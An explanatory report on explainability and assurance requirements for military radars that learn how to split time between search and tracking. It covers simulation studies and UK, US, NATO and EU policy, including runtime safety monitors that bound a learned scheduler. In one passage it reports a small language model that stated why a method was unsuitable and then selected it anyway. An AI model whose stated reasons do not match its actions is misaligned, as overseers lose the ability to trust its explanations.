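# Explainability requirements for military radar and sensing systems that make learned decisions

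## How a radar divides its time, and what changes when the division is learned

A multifunction radar uses an electronically steered beam to search for new objects, track known ones and do other tasks in turn. Warships, fighter aircraft and ground-based air defence units use these radars. Northrop Grumman builds one, G/ATOR, for the US Marine Corps, and says the US Army is also interested (Seck, 2026, *US Army showing interest in G/ATOR missile-killing radar, Northrop says*). All the tasks share one antenna, so the radar needs a way to choose where the beam points at each moment and how long it stays there. Radar resource management is the problem of deciding how to share a radar's limited time and energy among its tasks.

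Engineers usually divide a radar's time using priorities and formulas they write in advance. Researchers have also trained neural networks to do this, and a trained network can divide the time sensibly even though nobody wrote, or can state, the rule it follows. This is awkward for a military radar because operators act on what it shows them and an authority has to accept it before use. Explainability requirements are demands, in defence policy or engineering standards, that somebody be able to give operators and the authority reasons for what the system does. People disagree about how far these demands should go. Some want operators to receive reasons, while others would rely on testing and hard limits. Among those who want the allocation rule itself to be understandable, some would allow only rules simple enough to read, and others would train the network first and explain it afterwards.

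### Why search and tracking compete

An electronically steered beam jumps from one direction to another without the antenna moving. The textbook *Radar System Analysis and Modeling* gives this as the reason array radars suit tracking many targets at once. In its scheme, tracking takes priority, and search gets the time that tracking and missile guidance do not need. Microwaves & RF's *Algorithms to Antenna* describes how the radar steps through a grid of search directions, interrupts the search when a known target is due for another look, and then resumes searching. Sometimes the tasks do not all fit in the available time. *A Priority Based Scheduling Scheme for Search Track and Communications in MPARS* (2024) treats this as normal, and its scheduler delays some tasks to later time slots.

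A track is the radar's running estimate of one object's position and motion. It goes out of date unless the radar keeps looking at the object, and every look uses dwell time, the time the radar spends on one target or direction within a cycle. *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (Lu, Gursoy and colleagues, 2026) simulates a radar in which the strength of the echo relative to the noise grows in proportion to dwell time and falls with the fourth power of range. A target twice as far away therefore needs sixteen times the dwell time for an equally accurate measurement. If 0.1 seconds is enough at 5 km, the same accuracy takes 1.6 seconds at 10 km. Two targets at 10 km would then need 3.2 seconds, which is more than the 2.5 seconds this radar has in each cycle for all its tasks.

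Search has to cover the full circle in its share of the cycle, so each direction gets only a small part of that time. Because noise produces false detections, the simulated radar starts a track only after three matching detections within four successive scans. A lower chance of detection per scan can therefore sharply reduce the chance of getting enough detections to start a track. If each scan has a 90 per cent chance of detecting an object, four scans contain at least three detections about 95 per cent of the time. If the chance per scan drops to 50 per cent, they do so only 31 per cent of the time.

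A radar that gives too little time to a track may lose it. Between looks the track is a prediction, and with the settings in Lu and colleagues (2026), the allowance for unforeseen acceleration alone adds an error of about 12.5 metres along each axis per cycle. The radar points its beam at the predicted position, so if the target has turned, the beam is slightly off, the echo is weaker, and the next measurement is worse. If the radar gives too little time to search, it finds new objects late. During a ten-second delay, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second travels 2.5 kilometres.

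The people who use the result may not notice either fault. The crew of a missile launcher sees symbols on a display but cannot see the dwell times behind them. A stale track puts a symbol in the wrong place, and an aircraft that the radar has not yet found has no symbol. When two aircraft cross, a radar that looked too briefly may attach the first one's label to the second, and the crew may then fire at the wrong aircraft.

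### A learned division of a 2.5-second cycle

*Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management* (Lu, Gursoy and colleagues at Syracuse University, 2025) describes a learned system small enough to follow from end to end. The simulated radar watches an area 20 km in radius, tracks at most five targets, and works in cycles of 2.5 seconds. In each cycle, a neural network outputs five dwell times, one for each target, and the rest of the cycle goes to search. If the dwell times add up to 1.5 seconds, search gets one second.

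The policy is the rule that turns the radar's current state into an allocation, whether someone wrote the rule or a network learned it. Here the state consists of sixteen numbers. Ten are the estimated coordinates of the five targets, two per target. Five are tracking costs, one per target. A tracking cost is the radar's estimate of its uncertainty about a target's position, calculated by adding the variances along the two axes. The sixteenth number is a penalty weight, which the next paragraphs explain. Unused entries are set to zero. The state doesn't include a target's velocity, its identity or whether it is hostile. Any true explanation of this network's decisions in terms of its inputs can therefore refer only to positions, uncertainties and the penalty weight, and cannot say that the radar looked longer at a target because it was dangerous.

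Nobody tells the network which allocation is right. Training relies on a reward, a single number computed after each cycle:

reward = −(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + c₅) + βΓ − λ(F − 0.90)

The c terms are the five tracking costs, so good tracking raises the reward. Γ measures search as the area within which the radar can detect a target with 90 per cent probability, divided by a fixed reference area. The coefficient β is the value of search coverage in units of tracking error, and the team set it at 100,000. F is the fraction of the cycle used for tracking, 0.90 is the budget for it, and λ is the penalty weight.

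The budget limits tracking so that it leaves time for search. Detection range grows with the fourth root of search time, and the covered area grows with the square of range, so the area grows with the square root of search time. Search has a quarter of a second per cycle when tracking stays within its 90 per cent. If tracking takes 95 per cent, search time halves to an eighth of a second and the covered area shrinks by about 29 per cent.

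The penalty weight is not constant. After every cycle the training procedure adjusts it:

new λ = λ + 15,000 × (F − 0.90), and never less than zero

With the published settings, the penalty weight λ starts at 5,000. Suppose tracking takes 0.95 of the cycle. The overspend is 0.05, so the penalty is 5,000 × 0.05 = 250, and the weight rises by 15,000 × 0.05 = 750, to 5,750. If the policy overspends by the same amount in the next cycle, the penalty is 287.5. If tracking takes 0.80 instead, the bracket is negative, so the penalty becomes a small bonus and the weight falls by 1,500. A penalty of 250 is small compared with the average utility (the reward without its penalty term) of about 43,900 that Lu and colleagues report for the trained policy, but it grows if the overspending persists. After a hundred such cycles, or about four minutes of radar time, the weight is 80,000 and the penalty for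 the same overspend reaches 4,000.

This discourages overspending but does not prevent it. As written, the equations limit each dwell time to 2.5 seconds, but they allow the five to add up to more than the budget, or even more than the cycle. Overspending only reduces the reward, through the penalty and through the smaller search term βΓ. The weight is also one of the sixteen inputs, so the policy can choose different dwell times for identical targets and uncertainties if the radar overspent a minute earlier in one case and not in the other.

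### Why nobody can read the rule off the network

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network policy by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. *Adaptive Resource Management in Cognitive Radar via Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Lu, Gursoy and colleagues, 2025) describes the training procedure for a closely related system. The actor network takes in the state and outputs the dwell times, and the critic network estimates the total reward that will follow from that state and those dwell times. Both networks start with random weights, and each has a second copy that steadies the learning. In each cycle, the actor outputs an allocation, the simulator moves the targets and returns a reward, and the program stores the whole episode in a memory that holds up to a million of them. The program then uses a batch of 128 stored episodes to correct the critic's estimates, and shifts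 the actor's weights towards allocations for which the critic estimates a higher reward. It adjusts the penalty weight at the same time.

The discount factor is 0.9 per cycle, so a reward one minute (24 cycles) ahead carries about 8 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. The network therefore learns to do well over roughly half a minute, and training does not directly optimise its behaviour over ten minutes.

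The reward is no longer used once training ends. Lu and colleagues say this explicitly in their 2026 version, where the reward counts the targets that the radar has missed, a number available in a simulator but not to a radar in use. After training, the radar uses only the actor, a fixed function from state to dwell times.

Every part of that function can be inspected, so the common phrase "black box" can mislead. The actor in the June 2025 system has a layer of 256 units and a layer of 128. With sixteen inputs, five outputs and the usual offset for each unit, that makes 37,893 numbers. An engineer can print them all, but they do not amount to a rule that anyone can follow. The tracking cost of Target 3 influences the dwell time of Target 2 along 32,768 separate routes, some raising it and others lowering it. Each unit also outputs zero below a threshold, so the active routes change with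 the state, and a weight may matter a great deal in one situation and not at all in another. The scaling of the inputs makes the weights harder still to interpret: a coordinate of 10 km enters the network as 0.001, and a penalty weight of 5,000 as 0.0005. The trained policy does look longer at distant targets, but no single weight represents that behavior.

An engineer who wrote the allocation rule by hand could at least point to the line of code that produced a given dwell time. With a learned policy, engineers choose the reward, the training scenarios and the size of the network, and training produces the allocation rule. Any reasons the engineers can give are for those choices rather than for the rule itself.

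### Three decisions that may need explaining

A question about why the radar acted as it did may concern a single dwell. In one test run of the June 2025 system, the radar was tracking Targets 2 and 3, and the network gave more time to Target 3, which was farther away. An explanation would have to identify which of the sixteen inputs produced that difference. Such questions suit an engineer investigating an incident better than an operator, because the network makes a new allocation every 2.5 seconds, or 1,440 an hour.

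The question may instead concern a pattern over minutes, which can look unreasonable even when each dwell looks reasonable. In 2026 Lu and colleagues added two regions of heavy interference to the map and gave the policy no direct information about them. The interference multiplied the variance of the measurement error by seven in one region and ten in the other. Targets that entered a region became harder to track, their tracking costs rose, and the policy gave them more time. That is sensible in bad weather, but the extra time must come from search or from other tracks, and an enemy able to create noise around an unimportant aircraft might draw radar time to it in the same way. The team did not test this and names jamming as future work. A commander would learn little about whether the radar could be lured from an explanation of any single cycle.

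Both depend on the reward, which is chosen by people and not by the network. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management*, Lu, Kalia and colleagues (2025) tried sixty values of the coefficient β, from 0 to 300,000, in the same simulated radar and plotted the tracking and search performance that each produced. The results form a frontier along which better tracking generally means worse search. No point on it is the correct one, and the team suggests that operators pick one to suit the mission, which means deciding how much tracking error to accept in order to detect something new earlier.

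That choice visibly affects the radar's performance. In the system Lu and colleagues used to illustrate the training procedure, the learned policy tracked better than any of the fixed splits they tried, but it took longer to confirm new targets than every fixed split that gave tracking less than 90 per cent of the time. Their remedy was to raise the coefficient. (The coefficients in these papers are not comparable, since one version measures search by missed targets and another by area covered.) So if a crew asks why the radar was slow to find an aircraft, the answer may well be that the designers valued tracking more than search, and no analysis of the network's weights will reveal that.

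Designers also set priorities between targets through the cost function. For one experiment in 2026, Lu and colleagues placed an asset on the map that the radar had to help protect, and multiplied the tracking cost of each target by a weight that depended on its distance from the asset or the radar. The weight is 1 at just over 10 km, jumps to 5 at 10 km, and rises to 10 at about 1.7 km. The policy spent more time on targets inside the 10 km zone and, at times, less on search. The jump at 10 km was a design choice, which the people who made it could be asked to justify.

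### Terms

An explanation is an account, for a particular person, of why a system produced one output or pattern of outputs rather than another. In a 2022 paper on vocabulary for the US Department of Defense, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University recommended a distinction drawn by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, in which explainability concerns how an algorithm works and interpretability concerns what its output means. The two often serve different audiences. An engineer may want to know how sixteen inputs led to a dwell time of 0.8 seconds, while an operator may only want to know whether to trust a faint track.

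There are two ways to explain a policy. A readable policy is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output without a second model, such as a rule that divides tracking time in proportion to distance. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision that a separate method produces after training. The June 2025 paper uses a post-hoc method that fits a simple formula around the network's individual decisions to estimate which inputs mattered.

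Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably. Certification is an authority's formal acceptance that a system meets its requirements. Explanation is different from both, because an engineer can explain a bad policy, and a policy that nobody understands may pass every test an authority sets. One of the main disputes is whether explanations should nevertheless be part of the evidence for assurance.

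### How far learned radar management has come

Learned control of radars reached laboratory hardware some years ago, though for a task other than dividing the radar's time. *Experimental Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Spectrum Sharing Radar* (Thornton, Buehrer and colleagues, 2020), from Virginia Tech and the US Army Research Laboratory, compared several learning methods on a prototype radar that had to choose its waveform to share frequencies with other users. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Control for Radar Detection and Tracking* (Thornton, Kozy and colleagues, 2020), from much the same group, describes a prototype built from an inexpensive software-defined radio. The prototype divided the spectrum into five bands, noted which were busy, and selected a waveform in real time. These experiments show that a learned policy can run at radar speed, but choosing a frequency band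 is a smaller matter than choosing which aircraft to look at, and they don't show that a learned policy can be trusted to divide a radar's time.

The evidence on learned division of radar time comes from simulation. *Multi-Target Radar Search and Track Using Sequence-Capable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ewers, Cormack and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the radar maker Leonardo and the University of Glasgow, describes policies trained to point a fighter aircraft's radar in three dimensions. For search alone, a plain line-by-line sweep scored best, and the learned policies did about as well as pointing at random. For tracking, the best of three network designs left an average uncertainty of 391 on the team's measure, against 574 for the sweep, but the other two designs did worse than the sweep, at 727 and 765. The spread between runs was about as large as the averages. The simulation also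 left out the movement of the aircraft carrying the radar.

The most complete results come from Lu and colleagues (2026). Their policy started a track on a new target after 6 seconds on average. Three comparison methods, which reserved a fixed share of the cycle for search whenever the radar had something to track, took between 10.5 and 20.3 seconds. This is good evidence for letting the split between search and tracking vary with the situation, but weaker evidence for using a neural network to do it, because a simple rule based on distance scored nearly as well overall in two of the four test cases. The test was also mild, with never more than five tracks and simulated targets that moved at 0.5 to 2 metres per second, about walking pace. Lu and colleagues assumed that the radar can always tell which echo belongs to which target, and they left jamming and clutter (unwanted echoes from ground,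 sea and weather) to future work.

Two other 2026 papers move away from the large trained network. Hou, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Discover Fast Power Allocation Solution for Multi-Target Tracking via AlphaEvolve Evolution*, object that neural allocators are opaque and get worse when conditions differ from those in training, so they used a language model to search for a short formula instead. Their formula allocates transmitter power, not time, and they too tested it in simulation. *Small Language Model enabled Autonomous agent for Language-Conditioned Cognitive Radar* (2026) describes a radar that takes instructions in ordinary language and uses a small language model to choose the signal-processing method. In 8 of 180 trials with little data, the model repeated the instruction that one method, MUSIC, needs better-conditioned data and then selected MUSIC anyway, so evidently a system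 can give fluent reasons that don't determine what it does.

None of these studies ran a learned scheduler on a working radar. Armed forces and manufacturers seldom publish the schedulers in their equipment, so a learned one may exist without public knowledge. For now, arguments about what explanations such a radar should provide are based on simulations with a handful of slow targets and on experience with learned systems in other fields.

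## What defence policy and assurance standards ask for

None of the main British, American, NATO or European texts on military AI deals specifically with how a radar divides its time. A team fielding a radar with a learned scheduler would have to work from general rules, which require less explanation than their vocabulary suggests. Under these rules, people should understand a system as well as their jobs require, but nobody has to give a reason for each decision the system makes. The UK Ministry of Defence concedes in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) that giving such reasons may be impossible. The rules' firmest wording concerns testing and limits on behaviour.

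How far any of this applies depends first on scope, because a radar is not always part of a weapon.

### Whether a radar's scheduler is within scope

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. It uses the definition of "weapon system" in the department's dictionary, which includes a weapon and the related equipment it needs to work on its own. The radar of a missile battery fits that definition. A surveillance radar on an unarmed aircraft probably does not, even if other units fire based on its tracks. The same trained network could run in both radars, but the directive would then probably cover only the copy in the missile battery.

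The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also covers the battery's radar. It includes weapons that use autonomy to acquire, track and identify potential targets, provided that an operator still chooses which ones to engage, and deciding how long to look at each track is part of tracking. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review. The exemption also applies to operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms by engaging incoming equipment, such as missiles, in a sudden or massed attack, a category that includes much radar-guided air defence. The directive's duties on design and testing therefore apply to a typical air-defence radar, but senior officials do not review whether the team has met them.

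*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for a wider definition of a weapon system, under which the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike would itself count as one. A radar scheduler works one step earlier, determining the quality of the data in those feeds, so even this definition would not clearly cover it.

British defence policy has a wider scope. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 covers all defence projects that include AI, armed or not. Its examples include software that detects and identifies objects for surveillance, and reinforcement learning in command-and-control applications and autonomous systems. Radar scheduling is not among them, but the ministry calls the list non-definitive and says that, as a general guide, AI is in scope in particular when defence develops or buys it to meet a specific defence need,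 which clearly includes a learned scheduler. The policy excludes things like public search engines, predictive text and low-risk office tools. If the radar guides weapons, the project may also count as "AI in kinetic effects", to which the ministry gives special attention, and the team must refer it to the central AI policy unit if the ethical risk is high enough.

A radar scheduler fits awkwardly into one of the document's distinctions. The ministry separates robots and autonomous vehicles from "digital systems", which it describes as often more open-loop, meaning that their output doesn't feed directly back into their input. A scheduler moves nothing, but it runs in a closed loop because the dwell times in one cycle change the tracking costs that the network receives as inputs in the next. A mistake can therefore grow over several cycles, and a test that feeds the network isolated states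 would miss it.

The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, has issued a narrower notice, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025). It covers safety-related systems that influence an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features, along with other equipment that comes under the authority's design rules. That equipment includes military air traffic management equipment, so the notice probably covers a learned scheduler in an airfield controller's radar. It would cover a fighter's radar only if the radar affected the aircraft's safety, for example by feeding a collision warning. A warship's radar appears to be entirely outside its scope.

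### What British defence policy requires people to understand

JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice, which teams are to apply as far as possible. The UK Ministry of Defence calls the published first part its principal framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. It is slightly less binding than that suggests, because the cover note describes the document as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", with many of the supporting tools still in development. A team that cannot yet comply is to understand the risk and plan how to reach compliance, and a team that needs to depart from a requirement must assess and manage the added risk.

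Understanding is one of the ministry's five ethical principles for AI. It requires, in general terms, that the relevant people understand a system and its outputs to an appropriate degree, and that designers build in the means for them to do so. Under this principle, teams must identify the groups who deal with the system or its development, such as designers, operators, end users, regulators, civilians and allied forces, and must work out what level of understanding each group needs to act responsibly. The ministry uses "should" rather than "must" when it asks for explanations that suit the different groups and for mechanisms for understanding. A team that did the analysis and then provided rather thin explanations would perhaps have broken the principle, but none of the specific rules under it.

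For the five-target radar, the analysis would give quite different answers for different people. An operator needs to know that the radar spends less time searching when several tracks are distant, so new aircraft will appear later than usual. The crew of an allied ship that receives the tracks needs to know how out of date they can get. An engineer investigating a missed aircraft may need to know why the radar gave Target 3 more time than Target 2 in a particular cycle.

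The ministry doubts anyone can meet that last need. It accepts that designers and operators may know very well how a machine-learning system works in general and still find one decision "difficult or impossible to explain" in terms a person can follow. It concludes that "what matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." Testing can establish the overall level of risk even when individual operations remain unexplained, and people can then judge whether the benefit justifies that risk. A later section covers the similar position that acceptance of a radar should depend on tests and limits.

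The concession uses neither "must" nor "should", and the document's other recommendations still stand. The ministry recommends applying principles of transparency, explainability and interpretability to user interfaces, so that users can understand how the system behaves. It also recommends that all models come with appropriate explanations of their output and with measures of uncertainty that the various groups can follow. A team could reconcile these passages by explaining the system's general behaviour but not its individual decisions. For example, a display could show the share of the cycle that goes to search and the time since the radar last observed each target, which are accurate and useful regardless of how the network made its decisions.

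The measure of uncertainty is harder to supply. The simulated radar already calculates the uncertainty in each target's position, but its network outputs five dwell times with no indication of how reliable the allocation is or whether the present situation resembles any in its training data.

Secrecy also limits explanation. Teams must consider security, privacy and intellectual property when they help people understand a system, and where they have good reason to withhold a full explanation, they should find another way to give sufficient understanding. An accurate account of when a radar neglects search, for example, would help an enemy approach undetected. A model developed from classified data must also be classified at least as highly as that data, so the intended readers of an explanation that draws on the model's details may not be cleared to see it. Suppliers have secrets too, and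 the ministry recommends that contracts cover access to data, algorithms and models and the need for people to understand them.

"Must" is much more common in the requirements for testing. Developers must define the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a system is designed and shown to work. They must demonstrate acceptable performance across that domain, including at its boundaries and in realistic edge cases, and show that the system behaves safely when its inputs fall outside it. They must also put limits on the system's behaviour. After retraining, they must test old behaviours as well as new ones. Once the system is in use, someone must monitor both its performance and its surroundings.

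These duties would be demanding for the radar in Lu and colleagues' papers. Its domain is limited to at most five tracked targets, moving at walking pace, without jamming. The network has input slots for only five targets, so it cannot take a sixth into account. Somebody would have to decide what the radar does about the sixth and then demonstrate that the result is safe. A team that had demonstrated performance only in a simulator would also have to analyse, understand and mitigate the differences between the simulator and the final operational system.

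It is less clear how firmly the ministry applies all this. Each of its component organisations has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must supply a yearly statement of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on those statements, describes implementation as "at a formative stage" and states that the officers do not certify systems. Detailed guidance is still being issued. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* summarises a handbook from the ministry's Defence AI Centre that provides templates for model cards, short documents that record a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, and for system cards, which do the same for the wider system. A set of training cards, *The UK's AI Principles*, advises teams to build in interpretability and explainability from the design phase, but the cards have no legal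 force. In practice, a British project may meet much of its duty of understanding with written descriptions of the model that need not explain any particular decision.

### Where the chain from requirement to code breaks

Conventional safety-critical software relies on traceability. Engineers break requirements for the whole system into high-level requirements for what the software must do, break those into low-level requirements for how it must do it, and then write code and tests. An assessor can follow the chain down to check that the code implements each requirement, or up to check that each piece of code serves a requirement.

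Suppose a radar must confirm new aircraft within a set time. One high-level requirement might be that search always receives at least a tenth of the 2.5-second cycle, which leaves up to 2.25 seconds for tracking. The low-level requirement could then be to add up the tracking dwell times and, if the total exceeds 2.25 seconds, scale each down in proportion. A programmer turns this into a line or two of code. A tester enters dwell times that total 2.4 seconds and checks that the program multiplies each by 0.9375, so that they total 2.25 seconds.

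In the learned system, the same requirement exists only as a penalty in the training reward, and no part of the finished network corresponds to it. An assessor who finds a cycle in which tracking took 95 per cent of the time cannot trace the fault to a line of code. Nor can the assessor trace any of the network's 37,893 parameters back to a specific requirement.

The UK Ministry of Defence says that with machine learning, traceability often disappears in both directions at the low-level requirements, which makes it hard to ensure that the software does what the system needs. For learned behaviour, the ministry instead requires the team to demonstrate that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement.

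That wording suits a network that learned from labelled examples, because an assessor can examine the examples. A scheduler trained by trial and error learns from data that its simulator produces during training, so the argument depends on the simulator's realism and the choice of scenarios. The ministry also requires separate training, test and verification data. For a radar, the nearest equivalent would be scenarios that the training team had never seen, preferably from a different team and including some recordings of real flights.

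Engineers can recover part of the traceability chain by putting the scaling rule after the network. The limit on tracking time then becomes ordinary code again, and the ministry recommends full traceability for any requirement that a team can break down in this way. The rule guarantees search its minimum time, but it does not ensure that search gets more when it needs it or that the right target gets the longest look. Those are the decisions a network would be trained to make.

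Because the gap adds risk, the ministry wants teams to record why they chose AI over existing technology, and to have that reasoning agreed, whenever the component's risk is major or higher. This justification could be difficult to write for a radar, since a simple distance rule came close to the network in half of Lu and colleagues' 2026 test cases. The ministry also prohibits AI in any application where the "assurance risk" is too great. It uses this term for the danger that the assurance process itself falls short because requirements are imprecise, traceability is weak or behaviour is unpredictable.

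The Military Aviation Authority sees the same gap and prefers to address it through the design of the whole system. It considers that nobody can yet prescribe a way to resolve the differences in low-level requirements without what it calls architectural mitigation. Its main suggestion is a runtime safety monitor, developed by traditional methods, that bounds the overall behaviour. This separate, simpler component checks the learned component's output in use and overrides it if it breaks a limit. The authority also recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training. The notice doesn't mention explainability by name. It refers to the ministry's five ethical principles and identifies reliability as the most important for air safety.

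The authority is also less confident in testing than the ministry appears to be. It regards testing every foreseeable operating condition as infeasible, for AI and for other complex software, and as no substitute for proper assurance of the development process. So besides a large number of successful runs, an applicant must provide evidence of how the team set requirements, chose training methods and analysed hazards. The system must also be monitored in service for signs that the safety argument is wrong.

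The authority warns that systems which adjust their behaviour from real-time feedback would bring significant certification challenges. In the running example, the radar's network is fixed after training, but one of its inputs is the penalty weight. If the radar kept updating that weight in service, an assessor might well call the system adaptive. Holding the weight constant would avoid the question, but engineers would then have to retest the network with that value.

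The notice is guidance and creates no new duty. Two defence standards have more force because they bind a supplier once a contract invokes them. JSP 936 names Defence Standard 00-055, on the safety of programmable elements, as the primary standard for software, and notes that its treatment of AI is currently limited to machine learning. Defence Standard 00-056 covers safety management for whole systems. The usual British definition of a safety case comes from this standard and describes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that makes a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe for a stated use. "Comprehensible" applies to the argument, so a team could present a comprehensible argument about a network that nobody can follow, if the argument rested on tests and on a monitor.

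Whether these standards apply to a scheduler depends on what harm it could cause. A mislabelled track that leads a crew to fire on a friendly aircraft is clearly a safety problem. A late detection that lets an enemy missile through could count as a safety failure or a mission failure, and JSP 936 lists the two risks separately. A project should probably decide early which applies, because the decision affects how much safety evidence the supplier has to produce.

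### The American wording

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 uses the word "explainable" once, where it requires designers of a weapon's hardware and software to use technology and data that are, to an appropriate degree, "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". This requirement depends on the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference by outsiders, so a more dangerous system requires more transparency, auditability and explainability.

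The directive's sentence requires the technology and its data sources to be explainable, but does not mention individual decisions. It says "by" relevant personnel rather than "to" them, so these personnel must be able to explain the technology themselves, which is a demand on engineers and trainers at least as much as on displays. The directive does not define "relevant personnel". For a radar, a contractor's engineer who could describe the reward, the simulator and the network might satisfy the wording, even if the crew had never heard of any of them.

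The "auditable" requirement is easier to satisfy. Each cycle of the simulated radar involves sixteen inputs and five outputs, so at 1,440 cycles an hour, a log would need to hold only 30,240 numbers for each hour of operation. Because the trained network is a fixed function, an investigator with the log and a copy of the network could reproduce every allocation exactly. The log would show what the radar did and what information the network had at the time, but not why the network produced a given allocation.

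The directive's paragraph on operators requires an interface that is readily understandable to trained operators, gives transparent feedback on the system's status, and provides clear procedures for switching functions on and off, so that operators can make informed decisions about engaging targets. Its example is an interface that shows which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Here too, the directive does not require reasons for the system's decisions. A screen that read "automatic scheduling on, search at 12 per cent" would meet much of this requirement.

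The directive also incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020. One of them, "Traceable", calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates, with auditable methods and documentation. Despite its name, the principle does not require the line-by-line traceability that British assessors find lacking in learned software.

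The directive is far more specific about testing. Systems must go through rigorous verification and realistic trials against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures, and testers must analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour. These requirements would cover the possibility, which Lu and colleagues did not test, that an enemy could use interference to draw the radar's time. Where a weapon needs senior approval, officials check before fielding that operators can understand the interface and that training helps them understand what the autonomy can and cannot do. The word "explainable" does not reappear in the officials' checklist, where the nearest item is a general check that the use of AI agrees with the ethical principles.

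US Military Standard 882E, which the directive cites for system safety, grades software by how much control it has and how severe the results of a failure could be. For the most critical grade, engineers must analyse requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Analysing the code would reveal little about a learned scheduler, because the code is a short routine that multiplies and adds, and the trained numbers determine its behaviour. A Pentagon manual of December 2024, DoDM 5000.101, covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems generally, so a surveillance radar outside the directive's scope could still be tested under it.

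Retraining complicates all of these arrangements. The directive requires tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a system's autonomy algorithms on new data, and further testing after changes. Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out in *Winning by the Rules* that testing and review can take longer than a supplier needs to develop the next version, and that small changes in the training data can alter a large model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret. The radar network is tiny by comparison, but retraining it for a new region would still replace all of its parameters, so any explanation of the old network would need checking against the new one.

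The Pentagon is also short of people to turn the ethical principles into usable requirements. Citing findings by Congress's audit agency, Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office charged since 2022 with overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

### The rewrite of Directive 3000.09

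The directive's wording may change. On 5 June 2026 the president signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and called for a review every year after that. The instruction calls for deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities, but does not mention explanation.

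No rewritten directive seems to have been published by early December 2026. Wood and Hamilton, writing on 23 September, still described the existing review process in the present tense. An unpublished update could exist, but for now contractors and outside critics can read only the 2023 text.

Nobody outside the Pentagon can therefore say whether the clause on explainable technology will survive, but the political direction gives some reason to doubt it. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes an earlier order that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, which implied that the department would reassess its previous restraints. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, however, argues for updating the definitions without replacing them. For radars, changing the definitions could matter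 more than changing the explainability clause, because the definitions determine whether the clause applies.

### NATO and European texts

NATO's Principles of Responsible Use for AI in Defence, which the allies adopted in 2021, include "Explainability and Traceability". This principle commits them to AI applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", supported by review methods and by verification and validation at NATO or national level. The principles apply to all defence AI, including radar schedulers, but they are a political commitment and do not specify who should understand what. The UK Ministry of Defence describes its own principles as closely aligned with NATO's, and reported in 2024 that a NATO board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, which could eventually supply that detail. An advisory handbook for leaders from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited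 centre for the study of air power, lists algorithmic opacity and limited explainability among the risks of military AI.

The European Union has no binding equivalent. Its AI Act exempts systems intended exclusively for military purposes. The European Defence Agency's 2025 white paper, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, makes non-binding recommendations to governments and industry.

The most detailed treatment of explainability comes from civil aviation, in guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for machine-learning applications that assist people or work alongside them. EASA treats explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, about how an application produces its results. It separates the needs of developers, certifiers and investigators from those of operational users. It asks applicants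 to identify these groups, work out what each needs, and record enough data to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. It also asks them to consider, for each output, whether operational users need an explanation.

Guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, comes closer than any of the defence texts to covering explanations of single decisions, but it still starts from the need for an explanation. For a scheduler that makes a new allocation every 2.5 seconds, this approach would probably lead to explanations for investigators and a simple status display for the crew. EASA has no authority over military radars, but the Military Aviation Authority lists its guidance among the material that British applicants may consider, alongside AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for machine learning.

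The same list includes ED-324/ARP6983, a joint process standard from the European and American aviation standards groups EUROCAE WG-114 and SAE G-34. It is meant to set out how to develop and certify aeronautical safety products that contain AI, and may in time offer an accepted substitute for the lost traceability between requirement and code. The groups were still developing it in October 2025. Even once published, it would apply to a military radar project only if a contract or a military regulator adopted it.

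### The requirements side by side

| Document | Binding or advisory | Who must understand | Must single decisions be explained? | What evidence counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 Part 1 (UK) | Binding on the ministry where it uses "must"; teams may depart from it if they manage the risk | Every group that deals with the system, as far as its role requires | No; the ministry accepts that this may be impossible | Tests inside and outside the design domain, bounds on behaviour, monitoring in use |
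| Military Aviation Authority notice (UK) | Advisory | No group named | No | Safety case, development assurance, trials and analysis, safety monitors |
| Defence Standards 00-055 and 00-056 (UK) | Binding when a contract invokes them | Readers of the safety case | No general duty | A comprehensible safety argument with supporting evidence |
| Directive 3000.09 (US, 2023 text) | Binding on the department, for weapon systems only | "Relevant personnel"; trained operators for the interface | No | Verification, realistic trials against adaptive adversaries, retesting after changes |
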